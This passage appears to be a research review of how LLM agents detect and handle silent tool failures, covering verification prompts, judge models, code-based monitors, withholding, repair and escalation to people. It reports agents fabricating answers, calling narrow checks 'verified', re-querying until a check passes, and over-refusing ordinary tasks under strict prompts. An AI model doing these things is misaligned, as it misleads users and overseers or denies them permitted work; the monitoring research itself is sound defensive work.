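COMPARE helped most with searches and summaries, but it also made the models less accurate when the tools were right. For search, it kept the models from adopting 7.8 of every 100 wrong results, but lost 3.3 right answers for every 100 correct results. If both mistakes are equally bad, COMPARE is worth using only when about 30% or more of the results are wrong, which is far higher than a working tool's likely fault rate. The threshold for sub-agents is about the same.

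VERIFY almost entirely avoided this drawback, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. It may also work better in practice than in these tests, where a second search returned the same false answer. Still, agents given the instruction adopted 70% of the plausible search errors.

Kraishan instructed the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Across tests with and without extended thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 60.6% of silent failures without this instruction and 59.6% with it. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that a short disclaimer improved detection. Kraishan suggests that their test was easier because their models judged a single output on request, while an agent has to detect the problem in the middle of a task.

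Kraishan's result conflicts less with Yang and colleagues' than it appears to. The comparison includes fewer than 100 silent failures with the line and fewer than 100 without it, too few to detect an improvement of five points. The line also gives the agent no instructions for handling a surprising result, whereas VERIFY does.

### A reviewer or a judge

Dip and colleagues tested two prompts and two uses of a second opinion on their catalogue questions, where the server returns only a count and repeats its error on every call. The results for the seven open-weight models were:

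| Remedy | What the model is asked to do | Wrong answers, faulty runs | Correct answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer the question | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Caution | Distrust results it can't confirm, and say so if it can't determine the count | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Checklist | Check each result's fields, match with the request, plausibility and consistency | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Reviewer | Approve or criticise each call before it runs | 73.8% | 80.4% |
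| Judge | Label each result trustworthy or suspect | 71.7% | 80.7% |

The reviewer was the agent's own model with a different prompt. It saw the user's request, the tool's documentation and the conversation so far. The agent could revise a call up to five times, but the faults were in the server, so reviewing the calls could not reveal them. A reviewer might do better when the call itself is wrong, such as when a company size is in the wrong format, provided the documentation gives the right one.

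The judge was a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, which saw the task, the filters in the request and the count that came back. The agent received its verdict as advice. Wrong answers fell only to 70.8% even when the harness withheld every result that the judge called suspect, so the problem was not simply that agents ignored good advice. The judge had the same problem as the learned rules, because nothing in the count itself showed that it was wrong.

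The choice of judge also matters. Dip and colleagues first tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which flagged correct results as suspect even when its input showed that they had passed a consistency check.

### Whether the model has anything to compare

These results suggest that a model may be able to detect an error when the result conflicts with something it knows or can work out again, but that it can't detect an error that leaves no trace in what it has read.

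Dip and colleagues' judge provides the clearest support. When the same judge could also see the counts from the harness's follow-up queries, it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones. It had been capable of recognising the inconsistency all along, but needed the numbers that revealed it. (What the agents then did with its warnings depended mostly on the harness.)

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Confident wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% of runs when the system denied permission, and from 13% to 7% when a tool required a login. When the data was partial, they went from 38% to 40%. An agent can follow this instruction only if it detects that data is missing.

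The differences between tasks in Yang and colleagues' study also mostly fit this pattern. Models adopted 21.5% of wrong code outputs on math word problems, whose answers they could recalculate. They adopted 94.7% of false claims in a sub-agent's report when answering questions about a long document that the sub-agent had read for them.

Reasoning before acting adds no evidence, but it can help the agent use the evidence it already has. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning, agents fabricated more often, but the share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%. In these tests, reasoning mainly led agents to report failure honestly instead of giving confident wrong answers.

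However, the explanation is incomplete, because models often fail to use a conflict that they could detect. When Yang and colleagues gave models plausible false search results for questions that the models could answer without a tool, the models dropped the right answer more than half of the time, even for facts that never change. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the activations (the numbers that a network computes as it processes text) of three models that had just read a code result. Given one correct and one corrupted result, the classifiers ranked the corrupted one as more suspect at least 99% of the time. Some of these comparisons may have been easy, because half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign. But the high accuracy suggests that the models' activations contained information about the error that their answers often didn't reflect.

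### Overlooking a conflict in the data

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means that it should decline or ask a question. Some changes affect the user's request or the available tools, and others appear only in the tool results. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28%.

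In one of these tasks, an agent had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with location and symptom records. Two of the location records were only 10 minutes but about 7 kilometres apart, which is impossible on foot. The correct response was to report a problem with the data. According to the paper, all eleven models missed the problem, although its list of models names only ten, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

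Some of the models ran a verification tool that checked only whether the timestamps lined up, then reported the findings as verified. Others assumed that the user was "likely in transit". That is plausible, since 7 kilometres in 10 minutes is 42 kilometres an hour, an ordinary speed for a car. But an agent that relies on such an assumption should tell the user, and none of them raised a concern.

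A single division would have exposed this error, which suggests that agents also miss errors they have the means to detect. The paper's wider figures support this. When the reason to stop appeared in a tool result, 74% of the failures came from agents that had already received that result and carried on anyway. Another 23% came from agents that never reached it, and 3% from agents that acted too early.

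Models also need information about what a check covers. A harness can provide it by reporting "timestamps match" instead of "verified", which makes the agent less likely to mistake a narrow check for a general one.

### A monitor that checks what it can in code

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that uses a language model only for questions that code can't answer. In their first version, they asked a model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model couldn't establish whether an answer was right, so its verdicts were guesses based on how the answer looked.

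The final version has two parts. Once an error has appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, reads the record after each step and can send the agent a correction, at most five times per run. It looks for known patterns, such as repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks:

1. Grounding: code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, the monitor rejects the answer.
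2. Restatement: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
3. Recomputation: if the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it again from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
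4. Drift: a language model checks the remaining answers for one fault, which is answering a materially different question from the one the user asked. Its prompt tells it not to judge the numbers and never to reject an honest report that data was unavailable.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once. A mistaken veto therefore does much less harm than it would if the rejection were final.

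| Outcome | No monitor | Without the drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents. Correct answers rose for three, most for the two Llama models, but Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers fell by 5.7 points while its fabrication fell by 6.9 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model's advice during the task rather than from the final checks. That advice also uses the most model calls, an average of 6.4 per run.

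The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, it didn't fall at all. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue from half a table passes the check because recomputing the total from the rows it received gives $32,000 again. The advice during the task rarely helped either, because it starts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't cause one. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted.

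### Labels on sources

If a model can't judge whether a result is reliable, perhaps the tool's provider can supply that information. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and instructed six models to take the labels into account. Without the labels or the instruction, the models adopted 75.4% of the errors. They adopted 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". With numerical scores, they adopted 71.5% at 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95.

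The named source of a result made little difference. The models adopted 72.4% of the errors labelled as coming from Wikipedia, 72.2% from Reuters, 72.0% from Reddit and 71.1% from X. Even these labels lowered adoption slightly, so some of the labels' effect may come from the instruction to consider them. The 4.6-point gap between "Low" and "High" is a fairer measure of what the label itself does.

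All six models adopted fewer errors with "Low" than with "High", but the effect is small. The test also used labels chosen in advance, whereas a real provider would need evidence that a particular result is unreliable before labeling it "Low". With strong evidence, it would usually do better to correct the result or return an error.

### Training and steering

Training might seem a more lasting remedy than a prompt, but the methods that Yang and colleagues tried achieved little. They trained three open-weight models on questions with correct and false search results, using three main approaches:

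- Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Even when the examples included agents resisting false results, adoption fell for one model and rose for the other two, and accuracy on correct results dropped for all three.
- Direct preference optimization shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one, which here resisted the false result. Adoption fell for all three models, but by at most 4.7 points, and in that case accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points.
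- Group relative policy optimization rewards right answers, whether the search results are correct or false. It mostly preserved accuracy but increased adoption for two of the three models.

These were fairly small training runs, so they don't show what a leading developer could achieve. Training seems to work better when failures are visible. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a system that trained agents on tool calls with execution errors and raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%. Dip and colleagues trained a small model to refuse doubtful counts. It also refused on kinds of fault it had not seen in training, but like the judge it needed evidence, in this case the result of the harness's check.

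Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after corrupted and after correct code results, and added a multiple of that difference to the activations during generation. The models then generally adopted corrupted results less often. At a low setting, one Qwen model also became more accurate on corrupted results without becoming less accurate on correct ones. The other two models gained little accuracy, and at the highest setting all three became less accurate even when the tool's result was correct. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which developers normally don't have through an API.

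### Refusing more without judging better

An instruction can reduce wrong answers by making a model answer less often. This seems to have happened when Dip and colleagues told frontier models to run the count identity themselves before reporting a number, or else to say that the count couldn't be determined. The models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped to about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on those tasks fell from 98.6% to 29.2%.

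The models probably had enough turns to check, since each run allowed 16 and no question needed more than six extra queries. The researchers had only answer counts for these runs, so they couldn't examine why the models gave up. Whatever the reason, an agent that answers a fifth of ordinary questions correctly is of little use.

Liu and colleagues measured the difference between judging better and refusing more. They ran three models again with a strict clause in the prompt, which told the agent to decline or ask if the request was unclear, if the tools were inadequate or if a tool result contradicted the request. They then calculated a standard measure of discrimination:

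d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here *h* is the share the agent declined of the tasks it should have declined, and *f* is the share it declined of the tasks it should have acted on. The function *z* converts a share into a distance in standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. An agent that declines equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero. A prompt that only makes the agent more cautious raises both shares and leaves d′ about the same.

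| Model | Clause | Declined when it should | Acted when it should | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 44.0% | 91.7% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 75.1% | 84.7% | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 43.0% | 86.9% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 67.0% | 87.6% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.0% | 76.1% | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.77 |

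The clause improved the judgement of the two models that had declined too rarely, but Opus was already cautious and only became more so. Even a mild sentence allowing Opus to ask or decline reduced the share of tasks on which it rightly acted to 65.9%. Results with the strict clause probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the clause knowing which kinds of problem the benchmark contains. A developer should therefore test a warning on tasks with correct results as well as faulty ones, and test it again when changing models.

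### Rejecting a true result

A model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model may judge a correct result about a later event to be wrong. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it repeatedly rejected the claim that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes how Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year. The model labeled them as fabricated and cited details in them as supposed evidence.

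This anecdote is only indirect evidence about tool results, because Karpathy supplied the articles himself while the model's search tool was off. Once he turned the tool on, the model accepted the date. The anecdote does show that a model can produce detailed reasons for rejecting genuine evidence, so a judge's fluent explanation is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

A model can make the same mistake about events that are unusual but not recent. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it judged the injury highly improbable. Another model searched for supporting reports and treated their absence as evidence that an event hadn't happened. An agent could reject a correct tool result for either reason.

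In the best measurement for agents, the COMPARE instruction lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for search and 4.4 points for sub-agents when the tools returned correct results. The instruction prompts a model to weigh the result against its memory, which is least reliable for the recent facts that people most need a search tool to find.

A model can also give an out-of-date answer because it never read the new information, rather than because it rejected it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines 225 facts that changed after the tested models' training ended. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 open questions about such facts. The study records whether a model opened any of the pages its search found, because a model can't weigh the contents of a page it never opened. A developer who sees old answers should check the agent's record for opened pages before rewriting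 the prompt.

Models can also reject a result because they give too much weight to one field. In another AgentAbstain task, a record had the status "disputed", but a separate field stated that it was not disputed, and its file code meant "clear". The researchers intended this to mean that an earlier dispute had been settled. Nine of eleven models completed the task, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined. Asking the user would have been defensible, since the record contradicts itself. A note in the tool's documentation about which field takes precedence would have removed the ambiguity.

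## Deciding what happens to a result that fails a check

When a check flags a result, the harness determines what the model receives next. It can pass the result on unchanged, stop the whole task, or do something in between. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most forceful.

| Response | What the harness does | Main reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Passes the result on and records the flag | The check is often wrong, or little depends on the result |
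| Repeat the call once | Sends the request again and keeps the new result if it passes | Some faults clear by themselves |
| Warn | Passes the result on with a note about the failed check | A false alarm does little harm, because the agent still has the data |
| List other tools | Names tools that could do the same step | The agent may be able to get the answer another way |
| Withhold | Removes the value and explains why | The agent can't use a value it never receives |
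| Abstain | Reports that the answer can't be determined | No reliable answer is available, and a wrong one would do harm |
| Repair | Replaces the value with one obtained another way | The user still gets an answer |
| Stop for a person | Pauses until somebody decides | The stakes are high, and a person can find out more |

A harness can combine these, for example by repeating a search, withholding the result if it fails again, and listing other tools. It should check whether a payment went through before repeating it, as Mansoor and colleagues recommend.

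### A rule based on the kind of check

Dip and colleagues choose the response according to how certain the failed check is:

1. If the result passes every check, the harness releases it.
2. If it fails a check, the harness sends the same call again and releases the new result if that passes.
3. If the new result also fails, and at least one failed check is exact, the harness withholds the value.
4. If only learned checks failed, the harness passes the result on with a warning. The warning names the property that failed and any tools that could redo the step.

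A failed exact check shows that the API didn't answer the request as sent, but a correct result can fail a learned check. For both kinds, the harness estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good results the rule has seen. It withholds a value that fails a check if that check's estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 good results for a learned rule. The harness treats exact checks as having infinitely many good results, so their estimate is zero.

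No learned rule met the 1% cutoff in the researchers' tests on ToolMaze. The best-supported rule had held 52 times, which gave an estimate of 1.85%, so the harness only issued warnings in those tests. The researchers chose the cutoff after seeing earlier results, but any cutoff below 1.85% would have led to the same 2,448 decisions. A cutoff of 5% would have changed about a third of them.

The cutoff doesn't account for how common wrong results are. When they are rare, even a learned rule that meets it could withhold more correct values than wrong ones, so a developer who knows the fault rate should take it into account. The estimate of zero for exact checks also depends on the checks' assumptions, such as no field being empty and the data not changing between queries.

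Repeating the call in step 2 helps with temporary faults, but only if a check detects them. When a fault affected only the first call to a tool, agents completed 47.6% of ToolMaze tasks with this rule, compared with 39.9% with no repetition and 60.4% with every call repeated.

### Warning compared with withholding

Dip and colleagues compared several responses on their catalogue questions, where the harness found errors by testing whether the parts of a count add up to the whole. These are the results for the seven open-weight models:

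| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, faulty runs | Range across models | Correct answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warn | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had very little effect, and the agents usually reported the number anyway. They had evidently read the warning, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it.

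Agents did much better when the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined. The researchers conclude that agents give a number by default, even when they doubt it. The caution prompt, which gave similar permission without the check's evidence, had almost no effect. Even with the evidence, one model ignored the warning often enough to be wrong 59% of the time.

The judge model followed the same pattern. Even when the judge could see the counts from the harness's follow-up queries, if it only advised the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong, and agents reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge had flagged. When the harness withheld every result that the judge flagged on this evidence, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

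Removing the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. On average, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and for one model 24.8% were. For about half of the wrong answers, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed and then reported its count. This happened 130 times in this variant and 13 times when the harness removed the failed count.

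The three frontier models differed sharply in how they responded to warnings. The table gives wrong answers in faulty runs, with correct answers on fault-free tasks in brackets:

| Model | No check | Warn | Warn and permit abstaining | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% (98.6%) | 11.3% (77.8%) | 2.3% (86.1%) | 0.0% (100.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% (93.1%) | 53.9% (68.1%) | 35.9% (76.4%) | 0.2% (98.6%) |
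| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% (84.7%) | 63.2% (69.4%) | 45.1% (73.6%) | 1.4% (95.8%) |

Sol had the most wrong answers without a check and the fewest after a warning, while Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. All three also became less accurate on fault-free tasks when the harness used warnings. The cause is unclear. Withholding worked about equally well on all ten models.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern when agents had to track which steps of a project were done, blocked or cancelled. One large model completed 38% of the projects from the conversation alone, and 55% when it also had an accurate checklist. It completed 84% when the harness stated what the checklist implied for each request, and 98% when the harness also rejected actions that broke the rules. When the model reasoned before each turn,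 the last two methods no longer differed significantly.

In the same study, enforcing the harness's judgement on another benchmark made a smaller model do worse than leaving the model alone. The harness had to judge from free text whether a task was due, and it was sometimes wrong. This supports withholding a result when it fails a check that code can settle, and being more cautious when the check depends on interpretation.

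Agents are much more likely to heed a warning when it comes with a block. *AgentLTL* (2026) enforces rules about the order and arguments of tool calls by blocking any call that breaks them and explaining why. Agents insisted on the forbidden call only 4.08% of the time, even for the kind of rule they resisted most. But the corrections added about six tool calls for one model and ten for another. These agents could usually comply by making a different call, whereas Dip and colleagues' agents often had no way to get the right number.

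### How to withhold a value

A harness that removes a value must put something in its place, and the replacement affects what the model does. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for private records, such as an account balance, and made every tool reply unusable. They counted how often the model gave a value that the reply couldn't support, or gave a false reason for having none:

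| Tool reply | Status in the reply | Unsupported value or false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

A harness should return an explicit error when it withholds a value, because blanking out the number in a reply that still reports success could lead the agent to make up a new one. Sethi and colleagues expect that replacing silent failures with explicit errors would help, but they have not tested it.

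Dip and colleagues' harness replaces the count with a message that the count failed a consistency check twice. The agent may try a different query or answer that the count can't be determined, but it must not guess. The harness rejects an answer if its count hasn't passed the check, or if the count came from a query with fewer conditions than another query in the run. After two rejections, the harness answers that the count can't be determined.

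The prompt can also give the model a standard way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. The share of responses with unsupported values or false reasons fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. It was 6.5% when the prompt told the model to verify the result but didn't specify how to report failure.

The test didn't include any usable results, so it can't show how often the model would wrongly mark one FAILED. The status line probably helps less when a number is wrong but plausible, because the model has no reason to write FAILED.

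When an agent abstains, it should tell the user what went wrong. To abstain properly under Liu and colleagues' grading rules for AgentAbstain, an agent that finds conflicting sources must report the conflict clearly rather than silently pick one source. That is enough when the task is to answer a question. When the task is to take an action, the agent must also hold off on the disputed step.

### What withholding costs

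Withholding a result that fails a check prevents wrong answers mainly by leaving questions unanswered. In Dip and colleagues' faulty runs, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a count. One fault, in which the server ignored the word "not", probably caused most of the lost correct answers. With this fault, the server often answered the original question correctly but answered the follow-up queries wrongly, so the check failed.

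This trade can be described by coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Declining to answer to reduce errors is an idea much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals.

Dip and colleagues combined their results for faulty and fault-free runs to estimate what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Without a check, agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of their answers would be wrong. With withholding, they would answer 67%, and 3.3% of the answers would be wrong. Converted to outcomes per 100 tasks, the figures are:

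| Response | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Judge with evidence, advising | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| Withhold | 65 | 2 | 33 |
| Repair automatically | 77 | 3 | 20 |

Most of the missing answers would have been wrong, so the drop in coverage is less of a loss than it looks. Withholding avoids about 20 wrong answers and loses about three right ones, so it is clearly the better choice here unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

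Withholding works less well for other faults and tasks. On the six fault types that the researchers wrote later, it prevented fewer than two wrong counts for each correct count it lost. When the agents had to list matching records and the faults were new, withholding reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1% and wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%. That is worthwhile only if a wrong list does almost twice as much harm as a correct list does good.

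What to do with a rejected result also depends on how accurate the check is. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a language model review the last few messages after an agent had finished a customer-service task. In a simulated shop, it rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%), for less than a cent per task. In a small airline test, it rejected the same share of failures but 7 of 17 successes (41%). The reviewer had no access to the database, so it had to infer from the conversation whether the task had succeeded.

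That review also happens after the agent has acted. If the agent refunded the wrong order, rejecting its final report doesn't reverse the refund. Withholding a result before the agent acts on it avoids this problem.

### Repairing a value automatically

Automatic repair seems to be the best option in the table of outcomes, because it gives the most correct answers and almost as few wrong ones as withholding. In Dip and colleagues' version, when a count fails its check, the harness recalculates it by a different method and releases the new value if that method passes its own check. On the faults this repair was designed for, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong.

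The results were much worse on the six new fault types, which the researchers tested without a model on 216 queries:

| Response | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withhold | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repair automatically | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong counts, 53 came from errors that the check couldn't detect. The other 49 were values that the harness had "repaired" and marked as verified. In 34 of these, part of the server's data had timed out, so the new routes were incomplete as well. In at least 14 of those 34 cases, the repair replaced the server's correct count with a wrong one.

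Repair was sometimes the better choice. When the server skipped records that tied in its sorting order, repair gave the right count all 36 times, while withholding gave no answer. But the harness had no way to identify the fault, and neither did the user, because right and wrong repairs carried the same label.

In other experiments, repair worked better on faults that the designers had anticipated. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a harness that classified each failure and chose a matching remedy completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retries. In a separate test with a verifier, the harness reduced silent failures to zero. The paper claims this second result only for its controlled set of faults, and Dip and colleagues' experiment shows why it may not hold for other faults.

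A safer form of repair returns the agent to an earlier point and lets it try again. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled each flagged run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply generating another attempt. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, and the method required about one extra model call per run.

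The most effective hint in Dubey's method named the failed check but gave no values, so the method doesn't insert an unverified number of its own. However, rolling back the conversation doesn't undo a payment or an email, so the method suits failures that the harness catches before the agent acts. It also can't recover the right value if the tool keeps returning the same wrong one.

Dip and colleagues advise repairing only the kinds of fault that the check can confirm. A developer who repairs a value should also label it as repaired and keep the original, so that a person can compare the two.

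### When advice is enough

The best evidence for warnings comes from Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors. When a ToolMaze result broke a learned rule, the harness added a non-binding note naming the failed property and listing tools the agent could use to recover.

Across four models and 80 tasks with silent faults, the completion rate rose from 10.9% without the notes to 28.1% with them. Agents completed 62 task attempts only with the notes and seven only without them. A fifth model completed 5 of the 80 tasks without the notes and 20 with them. After a note, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

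The researchers then tested which part of the note mattered. Two models attempted 57 other tasks, and this time every tool result carried a general caution:

| What accompanied each result | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| A caution | 30 |
| A caution and a list of tools | 43 |

The caution made almost no difference without the list. In another test, a note describing the exact error did no better than a general one when both included the list. These tests could have missed effects smaller than about 18 percentage points, so details about the error may still help somewhat. The list also helped one model much more than the other.

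The list probably worked because it showed which tool could replace which. The agents already had access to the substitute tools, but the tool descriptions didn't include this information.

Notes helped most when the fault would otherwise have blocked the task. In a simulated shop, an impossible order status stopped most attempts without notes, and adding them raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the fault was a total that didn't add up, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without notes. Notes also didn't change the number of fault-free ToolMaze tasks completed, but false alarms accompanied five extra successes and five extra failures.

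The average results suggest that notes do no net harm even when faults are rare. But if the true effects lie at the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, the notes would help on balance only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault.

These findings are compatible with those of Dip and colleagues, mainly because ToolMaze often provides another route to the answer, whereas no substitute could supply the right count in the catalogue test. When the researchers added a list of recovery tools to their own warning in that test, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. But correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%, because the agents mostly reported that the count couldn't be determined.

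Some checks are also less certain than others. Panthi and Abdelfattah keep their notes non-binding partly because their rules are learned, so withholding every flagged result would remove some good data. The measured difference between warning and withholding is small, however. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, Dip and colleagues found 33.5% success when the harness warned about broken learned rules and 32.1% when it withheld the results.

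The studies also measured different things. Even with notes, 72% of the attempts in Panthi and Abdelfattah's main test failed, and the completion rate doesn't show how many of those attempts ended in a confident wrong answer. Runs that count as completed can also contain errors. In their test with faults based on real incidents, a corrupted value reached a later call or the final answer in about a fifth of the traceable runs without notes, and most of those runs still counted as successful.

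A harness can withhold a bad value and still help the agent find a good one, as the parameter check does by returning the permitted names. In Dip and colleagues' tests on real APIs, with the full set of checks, the three frontier models' rate of wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%, and 90.4% of their answers were correct.

### Choosing a response

The best response depends on which check failed and what the agent will do with the result. The table below is a reasonable starting point, but less evidence supports its last column. Panthi and Abdelfattah state that their results don't establish safety for irreversible actions, and Dip and colleagues mostly tested questions with numerical answers.

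| What failed | The result feeds a draft or another reversible step | The result feeds an action that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| An exact check on the request, such as an unknown parameter | Block the call and return the permitted names | Do the same |
| An exact check on the result, with another tool available | Repeat the search once, then withhold the value and list the other tool | Do the same, and block the action until a new value passes |
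| An exact check on the result, with no other route | Withhold the value and report that the answer can't be determined | Block the action and tell the user, or ask a person |
| A learned check | Warn, and list other tools | Pause the action until an independent source or a person confirms the value |
| A model's opinion, with evidence from other queries | Withhold the value if a wrong answer would cost more than a missing one | Pause the action and show a person the evidence |
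| A model's opinion, with no other evidence | Release the result and record the flag | Look for independent evidence before acting |

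## Sending a doubtful result to a person

When no further query can settle whether a result is right, and the action that depends on it is hard to reverse, the harness can escalate, which means pausing and handing the result or the decision to a person. A person can phone the customer, open a system that the agent cannot access, or recognise that a strange value is correct. But a person's time costs far more than a query, and people often miss errors too.

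### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this decision from two costs. A review costs *r* whether or not the result is wrong. Acting without a review costs nothing if the result is right and *L* if it is wrong. If the chance of an error is *q*, acting costs q·L on average, so the agent should escalate when:

q > r / L

Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $100. The agent should then ask for a review whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. It can estimate that chance from how often flagged results turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example with a 1% fault rate, about 37% of them were, so the agent should send a flagged result to a person before issuing the refund. If the same result were only going into a draft, where a mistake would cost $5, the threshold would be 80% and the agent shouldn't ask.

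If reviewers catch only a share *h* of errors, the limit rises to r/(h·L), so it goes from 4% to 8% if they catch half. The rule leaves out the option of declining to answer. When an unanswered question would do less harm than a review would cost, the agent can report that it can't determine the answer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that bias in the estimate of *q*, in either direction, also raises the average cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. For example, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points would escalate the $100 refund only when the real chance of an error exceeded 14%.

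### How models decide to escalate

The same researchers tested whether eight language models follow the rule. The four main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would rate a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model first made a prediction, usually with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. It then either acted on its prediction or left the decision to a person.

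All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy they required differed greatly. GPT-5-mini's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of the time, was 53%, while GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Under the rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% is right if it costs about 11 times as much. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they would probably have handed over most decisions even if they were always right. Neither a model's size nor who made it predicted its threshold. A developer who lets the model decide when to escalate therefore accepts an unknown cost ratio, which may change with the next model.

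Most models also overestimated their accuracy. The researchers inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated without the accuracy note, and that estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

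The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the rule:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation worked even better. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. But it had not learned to judge its own reliability. Without the accuracy note, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

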